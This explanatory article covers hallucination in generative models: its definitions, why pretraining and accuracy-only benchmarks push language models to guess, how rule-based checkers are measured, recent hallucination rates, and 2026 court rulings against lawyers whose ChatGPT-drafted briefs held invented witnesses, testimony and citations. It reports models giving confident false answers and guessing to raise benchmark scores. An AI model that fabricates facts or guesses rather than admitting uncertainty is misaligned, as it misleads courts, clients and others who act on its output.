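# Hallucination in generative models used for high-stakes decisions, and rule-based verification as a remedy

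## What hallucination is and how a checker is judged

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is plausible content from a generative model that is false or that its source does not support. Generative models are programs that learn statistical patterns from large collections of text, images or other data and produce new material of the same kind. The best known are large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT. Lawyers, doctors, companies and the engineers of automated vehicles now use such models in work where a mistake can lead to a lost court case, a wrong diagnosis or a death. One proposed remedy is to leave the model unchanged and have a second program, the checker, test each output against explicit rules before anyone relies on it. How much this helps depends on which errors the rules can detect and how often the checker itself is wrong.

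### Factual errors and faithfulness errors

A hallucination is a factual error if it conflicts with the world, and a faithfulness error if it conflicts with, or adds to, the source the model was given. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of each. A model that names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature makes a factual error, because Jon Fosse won it. A model makes a faithfulness error if it summarizes a news article in which TechCorp, a fictional company, misses analysts' revenue expectations, and writes that TechCorp exceeded them. A reader can find the second mistake by checking the summary against the article, without knowing anything else about TechCorp.

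The same two categories appear in a recent survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), and they usually cause no trouble, but they can conflict. Suppose a user supplies a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. The reply is true of the world but contradicts the passage. Liu and colleagues argue that every test of hallucination presupposes a reference that fixes what is true (a document, a database, a simulator), a view (the part of that reference open to the model), and a policy for conflicts between sources. The evaluator breaks the output into claims and marks each one true, false or unknown under that policy. The output counts as a hallucination if at least one claim is false. The reply about Holmes is therefore a hallucination if the policy puts the passage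 above general knowledge, and correct if it does the reverse.

This definition is lenient toward additions. If the summary had mentioned that TechCorp was founded in 1998, the claim would be unknown and so would not count. Research on summarization used a stricter definition. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) separated intrinsic hallucinations, which distort information in the document, from extrinsic ones, which add information that a reader could not infer from it. More than 70% of the single-sentence summaries in that study contained at least one of the two. Most of the hallucinations were additions, and over 90% of the additions were erroneous. The systems tested are long obsolete, but the case for counting additions as errors still holds, because a reader who has only the summary cannot tell a true addition from an invented one.

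Hallucination also occurs in images. In *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026) at the US Food and Drug Administration used a neural network to sharpen a CT scan at a quarter of its normal resolution. The sharpened image showed two loops of bowel where the full-resolution scan shows one continuous loop, along with a plaque-like structure that the patient did not have. A radiologist can recognize the distortion around an implant unaided as an imaging fault, but the second loop of bowel looks like anatomy. The error became clear only by comparison with the full-resolution scan, which a clinic that had taken only the low-resolution scan would not have.

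Better training would not remove every error of this kind. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) models the measurement as y = f(x) + e, where x is the true image, f is the scanner's effect on it and e is noise. Many different images x can fit the same y. If two of them differ by a detail that barely changes the measurement, the data are not enough to determine which is correct, and the network fills in whatever its training makes likely. The paper proves that a false detail can transfer into a reconstruction in this way only if it is almost invisible in the measurements. A reconstruction can therefore agree with all the scanner's data and still be wrong about the patient, and a checker that compared the image only with those data would accept it.

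### How a language model produces text

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. The model takes all the text so far, including the user's question, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling step picks one, usually from among the more probable, the program appends it to the text, and the computation runs again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

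P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

No term in this product compares the text with the world. After the words "The 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature went to", many novelists' names are plausible. Once the sampler has picked "Haruki", "Murakami" is nearly certain to follow, and a clause about alienation and surrealism, which fits Murakami's novels well, follows easily after that. The sentence is grammatical, specific and wrong. Fluency shows how closely a sentence resembles the training text, and a false sentence can resemble it just as closely as a true one. Often the probable continuation is also the true one, which is why the models are useful at all. But NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, treats false output as a natural result of this design, and warns that the reasoning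 or the citations offered in support of an answer may be false as well. (Why training also favors a guess over an admission of ignorance is a statistical question of its own.)

Many products now use retrieval, in which software fetches documents relevant to the question and gives them to the model to answer from. This supplies facts that the training data lacked. It also turns part of the factual problem into one of faithfulness, because the model can depart from a correct document. In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, the retrieved page describes Freedonia as a fictional country from a Marx Brothers film, with no real capital, and the model still answers that the capital is Freedstadt.

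### The dispute over the word

NIST prefers "confabulation" and notes that some commenters object to "hallucination" because it attributes human characteristics to a machine. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) give the psychiatric side of the argument in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*. A hallucination is a sensory experience with no outside stimulus, so the word implies that the model perceives, perhaps even consciously. Confabulation is producing a false memory without intending to deceive, as some patients with dementia or brain injury do, so the word implies that the system fills gaps with whatever fits.

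"Confabulation" is also a clinical term. In *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) argue that language models resemble confabulating patients in behavior but not in mechanism, since a model has no memory of past episodes to lose. They would not use the term for a model that repeats an error from its training data, because such a model is only misinformed. They find "hallucination" more apt for speech-recognition software, which receives a signal and sometimes transcribes words that nobody spoke. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses "confabulation" more narrowly, for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed.

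"Hallucination" has become the common term, whatever its faults, but some philosophers prefer "bullshit", which Harry Frankfurt defined as speech produced with indifference to truth. In 2024, researchers at the University of Glasgow applied Frankfurt's term to ChatGPT. On this view, a false answer is not a malfunction, because the same process produces correct answers with the same indifference to truth. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) proposes a Bullshit Index to measure that indifference. *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, an article in Times Higher Education, replies that the Glasgow argument misunderstands both the technology and Frankfurt, whose project was a moral one. The reply has some force, because indifference is an attitude and it is unclear whether a program can have attitudes. A check on the output doesn't need to settle that question. The claim about the Nobel Prize is false whichever term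 is used, and the list of laureates shows that it is.

### What makes a decision high-stakes

A decision is high-stakes when an error can do serious or irreversible harm, the error is hard to spot, and someone acts on the output. The last condition is easy to overlook because the usual categories of hallucination describe only the text. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) criticizes these categories for giving the same label to a hedged error that a user notices and discounts as to a confident one that the user acts on. NIST gives the example of a false summary of a patient's records that leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis or treatment. The summary harms the patient only through the doctor's actions, and the doctor relies on it to avoid reading the records.

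Better models do not necessarily lower this risk. NIST warns of automation bias, which is excessive deference to automated systems, and expects people to rely more on generative models as the models become more reliable. A person who has read two hundred correct summaries will probably read the next one less closely.

### Generator and checker

Automated checks are of interest because they do not tire as human reviewers do. The generator is the model that proposes an answer, a document or an action. The checker is a separate component that tests the proposal against a specification, the written or formal statement of what counts as acceptable. It then accepts the proposal, rejects it or sends it back.

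Some writers hold that language models need such outside help. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) reviews a proof that every computable language model must answer some question wrongly. The proof goes through the model's successive states and constructs a "correct" answer that differs from the output of each. Cossio concludes that language models should not make safety-critical decisions without guardrails, knowledge bases or human control. That advice is sensible, but the proof gives it little support. It shows that errors exist relative to a standard built to contradict the model, and it does not show how often models err on the questions people really ask. A stronger, practical argument is that for many tasks, testing a proposal against stated conditions is much easier than producing a good one.

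Checkers come in several kinds. Suppose a bank has a language model draft decisions on loan applications.

- A lookup compares an item with a trusted list, for instance the applicant's account number with the bank's register.
- A fixed rule tests a condition, such as a ceiling on the loan of four and a half times yearly income.
- A logic solver, a program that works out whether a set of formal statements can all be true together, handles rules that interact, such as an exception for guarantors that lapses above a certain level of debt.
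- An LLM judge is a second language model, which reads the draft letter and the file and returns a verdict on whether they agree.
- A person, here a loan officer, can read the file and telephone the applicant.

Lookups, fixed rules and logic solvers are rule-based checkers, which always give the same verdict on the same input. That verdict can still be wrong, because if the bank has entered the wrong income ceiling, the checker will apply it every time. A rule also needs its input in a definite form, so someone has to translate a letter in ordinary English into logic before a solver can test it. When a machine does the translation, the step is called autoformalization. If the machine mistranslates the letter, the solver can produce a valid proof of the wrong statement.

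An LLM judge needs no translation and can assess wording that no rule anticipates, but it is also a generative model and makes errors of its own. In *Safeguarding large language models*, Dong, Mu and colleagues (2025) survey "guardrails", software that monitors and filters a language model's inputs and outputs. They describe Llama Guard, a model that Meta trained to sort prompts and replies into categories the user specifies, and conclude that its reliability is not guaranteed because the result depends on how well the model interprets those categories. Guardrails AI, also covered in the survey, works mainly by rule. A developer specifies the required structure and type of the output, and the software tests each output against that description. If an output fails, the software can write a corrective prompt, have the model try again and test the new version. An output can pass these format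 tests and still contain false statements.

When an output fails the check, the system can send it back to the generator, abstain, or escalate. To abstain is to decline to answer, for example with "I don't know". To escalate is to withhold the output and pass the case to a person.

### Precision, recall and false-positive rate

A checker can fail in two directions, by accepting wrong outputs and by holding back right ones, and a single score for accuracy hides the difference. Take 1,000 answers from a generator, of which 100 are wrong, and a checker that sorts them like this:

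| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 810 | 5 | 815 |
| Held back | 90 | 95 | 185 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of accepted outputs that are correct, here 810 of 815, or 99.4%. Recall is the share of correct outputs that the checker accepts, here 810 of 900, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that the checker accepts, here 5 of 100, or 5%. The checker reduces the error rate from 10% of all answers to about 0.6% of accepted answers, but it also rejects 90 correct answers.

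People easily confuse the 5% with the 0.6%. The false-positive rate describes how the checker treats wrong answers, while precision depends on the generator as well. If p is the share of the generator's answers that are wrong, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

precision = r(1 − p) / [r(1 − p) + fp]

If the same checker screens 1,000 answers from a worse generator, one that is wrong half the time, it accepts 450 right answers and 25 wrong ones. The error rate among accepted answers rises to 5.3%, although the checker has not changed. If a better generator gets only 10 answers in 1,000 wrong, the checker holds back on average 99 right answers and between 9 and 10 wrong ones. A person who reviews the held answers then finds no error in about nine out of ten, and may well start to approve them without careful review.

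Either kind of failure is easy to eliminate alone. A checker that rejects everything has a false-positive rate of zero, and one that accepts everything has perfect recall, but neither is useful. Useful checkers fall between these extremes, and many have an adjustable threshold. In Kc and colleagues' detector for medical images, an aggressive setting flags more hallucinated patches but also more faithful ones. Kc and colleagues use "positive" in the opposite sense from ours, as work on detectors often does, to mean a patch flagged as a hallucination. Their false positive is therefore good content wrongly flagged, which in the table above would be one of the 90 right answers held back.

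## Why language models guess, and how often they do in 2026

The precision of a checker depends partly on how often its generator is wrong, and language models are wrong more often than they need to be because they answer many questions they could decline. In November 2025, three chatbots were asked "What does PGGB stand for?" ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named a closed-end investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none said it did not know. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) trace such answers to two causes. The first stage of training creates a statistical tendency to make up facts, and the tests developers use to compare models then reward guessing.

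### From producing text to recognizing valid text

Developers first train a model on a very large body of text to predict the next token. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. False statements in the text are one source of false output, but Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model would make errors even if every sentence in its training text were true.

Some models never err, and the proof has to account for them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, gives two examples: a model that answers "I don't know" to everything, and one that only repeats documents from an error-free training set. Both are poor models of language because neither produces text in the proportions in which people write it. The theorem must therefore specify how far a model has to depart from those proportions to avoid errors.

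It does so by comparing two tasks, generating valid text and recognizing it. Let X be a finite set of plausible texts, divided into valid texts V and errors E. The training text follows a probability distribution p, which assigns zero probability to errors. The trained model has a distribution p̂, and its error rate, err, is the probability that it generates a text in E.

Now suppose an examiner shows the model one text at a time. Half the time the text comes from p, and half the time the examiner picks an error at random, each with equal probability. The task is to label the text as valid or not. A language model can do this without further training, because it already assigns a probability to every text. It labels a text valid if that probability exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and invalid otherwise. Call the share of texts that it mislabels err_iiv, for "is it valid".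 Then

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with a birthday, which has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. If T is the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, then δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)|, the gap between the share of the model's output that falls in T and the share of the training text that does.

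The factor of 2 comes from looking at the two possible mistakes in labeling:

- If the model labels an error as valid, it must give that error a probability above 1/|E|. The examiner shows it with a probability of only 1/(2|E|), so the error adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.
- If the model labels valid text as invalid, it has given that text too little probability. A calibrated model puts as much total probability below the threshold as the training text does. Valid texts down there can take up at most |V|/|E| of it, since each gets 1/|E| or less, and the rest must go to errors.

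If a person's birthday is missing from the training text, a model that has learned only the format of a date gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model labels every date invalid. It misclassifies only the true date, which makes err_iiv one half. With δ at zero, the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

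A model that always answers "I don't know" is equally bad at labeling, yet makes no errors. If the training text always gives the date, this model puts all of its probability on a reply that the text never contains, so δ equals 1 and the bound drops below zero. The theorem thus allows a model to avoid errors by abstaining, but only if the model is poorly calibrated.

Pretraining tends to push δ toward zero. It minimizes cross-entropy, the average of −log p̂(x) over the training text. Kalai and colleagues show that multiplying the probabilities of all the texts in T by a common factor, then rescaling the total to 1, changes the loss at a rate of exactly δ. If δ is not zero, a small adjustment of this kind lowers the loss, so an optimizer that can make such adjustments will keep making them until δ is close to zero.

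### Facts that appear once

Spelling follows patterns, so a large model can easily label it as correct or incorrect and rarely misspells a word. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues derive a more specific bound from the singleton rate, which is the share of training examples whose question is answered exactly once in the training set. If eight of ten examples give Einstein's birthday and the other two, from obituaries, give the birthdays of two other people, the singleton rate is 20%.

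The singleton rate matters because of a result that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. The share of a sample that occurs exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next draw will be something new. For a birdwatcher who has recorded ten birds, two of them the only ones of their species, the chance that the next bird will be of a new species is about 20%. Likewise, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in training, about one birthday question in five will concern a birthday that the model never saw, and a calibrated base model will get nearly all of those wrong. The paper's rule is therefore that the model should err on at least 20% of birthday questions. The errors need not fall on the facts that appeared once, since a model could memorize those. Their share only indicates how many other facts are missing from the training data.

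"At least 20%" is a rounded statement. For N training examples, the full theorem gives, with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the singleton rate and min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, 364 for birthdays. With δ at zero and a billion examples, a singleton rate of 20% guarantees an error rate of about 19%. With a million examples it guarantees only about 8%, because the third term is then nearly 12 points.

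The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, treats answers that never appeared in training as if they were drawn after training finished, since training cannot depend on them. The model's labels for these answers are then no better than coin flips, so its err_iiv is at least about half the probability of meeting an unseen fact. The first theorem multiplies this by 2, which raises the lower bound on the model's rate of generated errors to about the full probability. The supplement also describes a calibrated learner that comes close to this minimum by memorizing what it has seen and picking uniformly among the possible answers to everything else.

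That learner also shows why adding more "I don't know" to the training text does not help much. It abstains on unseen questions exactly as often as the writers of the text did. But the writers abstained when they didn't know the answer, and the model's gaps in knowledge are different from theirs.

In simulations reported in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), the hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% as the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data grew. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the corpus, made the models less calibrated and in some cases halved the hallucination rate, as one would expect if calibration forces models to make these errors.

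Rare facts do not explain all hallucinations. Authors mention their publications on web pages, in CVs and in other people's reference lists, so few publications should appear only once, yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model itself is at fault, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Counting letters is a clearer case. When asked in 2025 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. The word has one D, but the model processes text as tokens rather than individual letters.

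### Why the theorems stop at pretraining

The mathematics relies on the simplifying assumptions that the training text contains no errors, that training questions come from the same distribution as later ones, and that each fact can be written in only one way. The result on facts seen once also assumes that correct answers are random and independent of one another, which is roughly true of birthdays but false of most knowledge. For example, someone who has never read that a French novelist wrote in French can still work it out. Dropping the first three assumptions would probably raise the error rate, while dropping the last could lower it.

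Developers deliberately give up calibration after pretraining, when they use human ratings and other feedback to train the model to follow instructions and avoid false statements. A model that has learned to say "I don't know" where its training text would have named a date is no longer calibrated to that text. The inequality still holds, as it does for any model, but δ may now be so large that the bound is zero or negative and excludes no error rate. The theorems therefore explain the errors of base models but set no minimum error rate for ChatGPT or any other finished product. Kalai and colleagues say that well-aligned models *should* be poorly calibrated in this sense.

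### Why accuracy rewards a guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that, even if later training can remove these errors, they persist because of how benchmarks are scored. Benchmarks are the standard tests developers use to compare models, and most report accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. This holds even for a birthday picked at random, which has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

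Two OpenAI models illustrate the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and abstained on 2.6%. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on 63.2%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, even though it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. With a prompt that ruled out abstaining, GPT-5-mini answered 21.8% correctly and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy in the first test came from declining to guess.

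This way of scoring is common. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks from four leaderboards and found that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for expressing uncertainty, and the credit is small. In WildBench, a language model grades replies on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, an unhelpful reply scores 3 or 4, while a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations scores 5 or 6.

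According to this argument, adding a separate test for hallucination would change little as long as developers choose between models by their accuracy. The argument about incentives is plausible, but the paper does not measure how much of any model's guessing comes from benchmark scores rather than from incomplete training or the ratings of users who prefer a definite answer.

### The threshold for answering

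Examiners have long discouraged guessing by deducting points for wrong answers. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and an error −L. If the probability of being right is q, the expected score for answering is

q × 1 − (1 − q) × L

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, that is, when q(1 + L) > L. The threshold is therefore

t = L/(1 + L)

For a penalty of 3, t = 3/4, so a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. At 80% the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, and at 60% it is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. A penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 50% and a penalty of 9 at 90%. With no penalty the threshold is zero, which is ordinary accuracy. (*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a test of scoring rules on open models, notes that the 2025 preprint misprinted the penalty for the 75% threshold as 2. A penalty of 2 would give 67%.)

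An examiner can create the same incentive by giving credit for abstaining instead of penalizing errors. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an error 0 and an abstention t, a model again does best to answer only when its chance of being right exceeds t. A credit of 0.75 points sets the same threshold as a penalty of 3 points per error.

The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on how the answer will be used. An invented acronym does less damage than a wrong weight limit for an elevator, but the question alone does not specify the penalty. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the prompt, and call such a question "open rubric". A model can then guess where errors are harmless and abstain where they could do serious harm. Exams for people work this way, since students usually know how the examiner will mark a wrong answer.

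### The SimpleQA experiment

To see whether stated rules would encourage developers to reduce hallucination, Kalai and colleagues put the SimpleQA questions to four models in February 2026: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They compared each model's plain answers with those it gave under a simple consistency check. The model answers the question twice, independently. The same model then sees both answers and judges whether they agree. If they do, the system returns the first one, and if not, it replies "I don't know". (Semantic entropy, a more elaborate detector, also works by comparing several answers.)

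The table gives the mean score per question, first without the check and then with it.

| Model | Rule unstated, penalty 0 | Rule unstated, penalty 1 | Rule stated, penalty 0 | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
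| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowers every model's plain accuracy, shown in the first column, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would leave it out. But it also removes many errors. The second column, with a penalty of 1, shows the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so the difference between the first two columns is the error rate. The check cuts that rate from 44% of all questions to 14% for GPT-5, and from 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro.

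The same arithmetic gives approximate recall and false-positive rates for the consistency check, which passes an error if the model makes it the same way twice. The check kept about 86% of GPT-5's right answers. It let through about a third of GPT-5's wrong answers and about two thirds of Claude Opus 4.5's.

When the prompt stated the rule, the check improved scores at all four penalties (0, 1, 3 and 9). At penalty 0, however, the prompt told the models never to abstain, so Kalai and colleagues replaced the check with a procedure in which the model picks the better of its two answers. The gains of 1 or 2 points in that column come from choosing between answers, so they don't measure the effect of abstaining. The second column shows that the check also raises scores under a penalty that the prompt never mentions. Stating the rule mainly changes the models' own behavior, as when Grok 4's score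 without the check rose from 0.02 to 0.22.

None of the models adjusted enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, even though the prompt stated the rule. A program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher. In all cases but one, the models abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, but a model can do that and still answer far too many questions. To tell whether a model is following the threshold or only abstaining more often, we need to know how confident it is on each question. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* estimates this by making the model answer first and then asking how likely the answer is to be correct.

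The experiment shows which of two systems a benchmark would rank higher. Nobody trained a model on the new scoring, so it is still a prediction that the scoring would make future models hallucinate less. Kalai and colleagues also concede that people rarely put a confidence threshold in their questions, so a model could do well on open rubrics and still guess in everyday use.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

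*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) argues that no training or scoring could ever eliminate hallucination, and Cossio's case for guardrails relies on its proof. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli treat a language model as a computable function that takes a question and returns a string, and the truth as another function, f, with exactly one correct output for each question. They say a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from f on at least one question.

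We can also construct a truth that contradicts every training state of a whole family of models. We number all their states and all possible questions, then define the correct answer to question n to differ from state n's output. Every state is then wrong about at least one question. If the correct answer to question n must differ from the outputs of states 1 through n, every state is wrong about infinitely many questions.

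In the formal setup, "I don't know" is a string like any other, so it counts as an error wherever f has a different answer. That is an odd use of "hallucination", and Xu and colleagues relax it in their discussion. They accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that a model may decline any number of questions before it answers one. They then claim that once a model answers a question outside its training data, the answer is wrong under *some* possible truth. The proof does not establish that the answer is wrong in the actual world, or that a model cannot decline the questions it would get wrong. It does not apply to a program that answers only from a list of verified facts and otherwise says "I don't know".

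OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) states that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain. This does not contradict the theorem, which rules out a general problem solver that answers every question correctly whatever the truth may be. Drafting a loan decision does not require such a solver.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, challenge the argument on different grounds. They accept that every model errs on infinitely many questions, and prove a stronger version in which this happens to all models with the same set of correct answers. But an infinite set of questions can have a very small probability of being asked. If users ask the first question on an infinite list half the time, the second a quarter of the time, the third an eighth, and so on, then all the questions after the twentieth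 together come up less than once in a million times. They prove that with enough good training data and a suitable algorithm, the probability of a hallucination can be made as small as one likes.

Having enough data is difficult because real training sets are finite, and many facts appear in them once or never. Kalai and colleagues' result on rare facts applies here. The errors that matter in practice come from this shortage of data and from answering anyway, and neither has much to do with computability.

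The computability argument is more useful for particular tasks. Listing every string of n characters from a two-letter alphabet takes at least 2ⁿ steps, so a model whose running time grows more slowly must fail once n is large enough. Xu and colleagues also note that their main theorem does not apply to a model with access to a database, a logic program or hand-written rules, because these carry information about the truth that the training examples did not. They regard such aids as promising but leave open how well the aids would work on a large scale.

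### Current rates

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from a company that tests AI models, measures how often current models answer wrongly when they could abstain. Its questions test factual recall in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. It reports three figures:

- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
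- The net score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, on a scale from −100 to 100. This is the scoring rule above with a penalty of 1.
- The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did *not* get right. The others in that group are abstentions and partial answers.

As of November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the benchmark, 68%, and a net score of 46. The difference between the two figures means that it answers about 22 of every 100 questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the 32 questions it does not get right, or roughly 69%.

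Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate of any model, at 4%, and gives at most 4 wrong answers per 100 questions. But its accuracy must be below 50%, because its net score is outside the top three, and so no higher than about 46, and there are few wrong answers to subtract. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. Per 100 questions, that means about 59 right answers, 4 or 5 wrong ones and 37 questions without a full answer.

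Accuracy and hallucination rate can diverge because accuracy measures what a model knows, while hallucination rate measures what it does when it does not know. Even a very weak model can have a low hallucination rate if it declines to answer nearly every question. On an earlier version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model small enough to run on a phone.

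A model can become more accurate and still hallucinate more. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Claude Fable 5.1 with its predecessor, Claude Fable 5, on the earlier version of its benchmark. Accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%, and the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. Per 100 questions, the newer model gave about 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones, so the net score did not change. A leaderboard that ranked by accuracy would have placed the newer model higher.

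Net scores have improved over a longer period. When the benchmark was new, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, reached 13, as The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported. GPT-6 Astra later reached 44 on the same version. Version 1.1, introduced in October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it. Because of this selection, an error rate of 22% on the remaining questions is not the rate a user would see in ordinary conversation.

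Which model is safer to use depends on how harmful an error is. With a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, Claude Fable 5.1 would score 68 − 3 × 22 = 2 per 100 questions and Gemini 4 Carbon about 45. With a penalty of 9, the scores would be −130 and about 17, although either model might abstain more often if the prompt stated the penalty. On these answers, Claude Fable 5.1 scores higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half the credit for a right one.

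## Invented case law and testimony in court filings

Language models reliably learn the format of a legal citation because it is rigid (two names, a volume, a series of law reports, a page, a court, a year), but the numbers are arbitrary and hard for a model to get right. A lawyer who asks a chatbot for a supporting precedent may therefore get one that looks correct but does not exist. In *Capital Standard v. U.S. Bank National Association*, a Florida appeals ruling, Rothstein-Youakim (2026) dates wide public awareness of the problem to *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a federal court in New York imposed a $5,000 fine after lawyers cited invented cases and then gave evasive answers about them.

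### The New Mexico murder appeal

In 2025 a court sentenced Oscar Renee Sandoval to life in prison for murdering the mother of his children. Stephen Aarons, a private attorney in Santa Fe, took on the appeal and had to write the brief in chief, the defense's opening account to the appeal court of what happened at trial and what was wrong with it. He gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other case materials and presumed he would get "a bulletproof summary", according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. He signed and filed the brief without verifying its facts or law.

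The brief cited testimony from four witnesses who never existed: Officer Michelle Amarillo, Officer Sanchez, Manal Al-Jibury and Teresa Marquez. It also attributed false testimony to three other people. According to the brief, Danny Stanton testified that the defendant had threatened him, Linda Stanton that her husband had received threats, and Mariah Chavez about the shooter's clothing and appearance. Bot Mutiny's *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026) summarizes the New Mexico Supreme Court's order, which lists the two groups separately. *Lawyer Cites ChatGPT-Invented Fake Witnesses in Murder Appeal* (Cole, 2026) calls the Stantons invented too, but the order does not list them among the fabricated witnesses. The brief also misrepresented two of the court's own earlier decisions, *State v. Lopez* and *State v. Manus*.

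The false testimony is a faithfulness error, because ChatGPT had a transcript and departed from it. Some of it hurt Sandoval's case, because his own lawyer told the state's highest court that a witness had testified to receiving threats from Sandoval.

At a hearing on August 21, 2026, Aarons said he had trusted ChatGPT because he had heard of doctors using AI for medical research. One justice replied that her 13-year-old nephew and her 75-year-old stepmother both knew about hallucinations. Aarons also admitted that he had not told his client. He had told only Sandoval's family that there was a problem with the brief, and had not mentioned ChatGPT to them. On September 9 the court's five justices unanimously held him in direct contempt and found that he had shown "a lack of remorse and a lack of concern for his client". They ordered him to pay $5,000 to a fund that protects lawyers' clients,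 referred him to the state's Disciplinary Board, and barred him from appearing before the court until any disciplinary proceedings are over.

Sandoval kept his appeal but has to start it again. The court struck every brief filed so far, appointed the public defender's office to represent him and planned to hear the case in its 2026–2027 term.

### Other rulings of 2026

The Florida case, a property dispute, involves a different kind of error. Kenneth Keefe, the losing side's lawyer, filed an amended opening brief that cited or quoted real cases at least 31 times for things they do not say. One of them, *Miami Country Day School v. Bakst*, concerns whether a houseboat qualifies for a homestead exemption. Keefe cited it on the rights of good-faith property buyers. The opposing bank pointed out two of the misused cases in its answer. Keefe then filed a reply with 15 more errors, including a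 citation to a nonexistent case, *Board of Regents v. Wilson*.

In January 2026 the judges sent Keefe a list of all 46 and ordered him to explain them. He replied more than a month later that he had used AI as a "supplemental research tool" without fully appreciating that it could produce false citations. The court concluded that AI was his main or only research tool. It fined him $1,500, made him pay the bank's legal fees for answering the brief, and referred him to The Florida Bar. His clients lost the appeal, which was decided on corrected briefs he had filed in the meantime.

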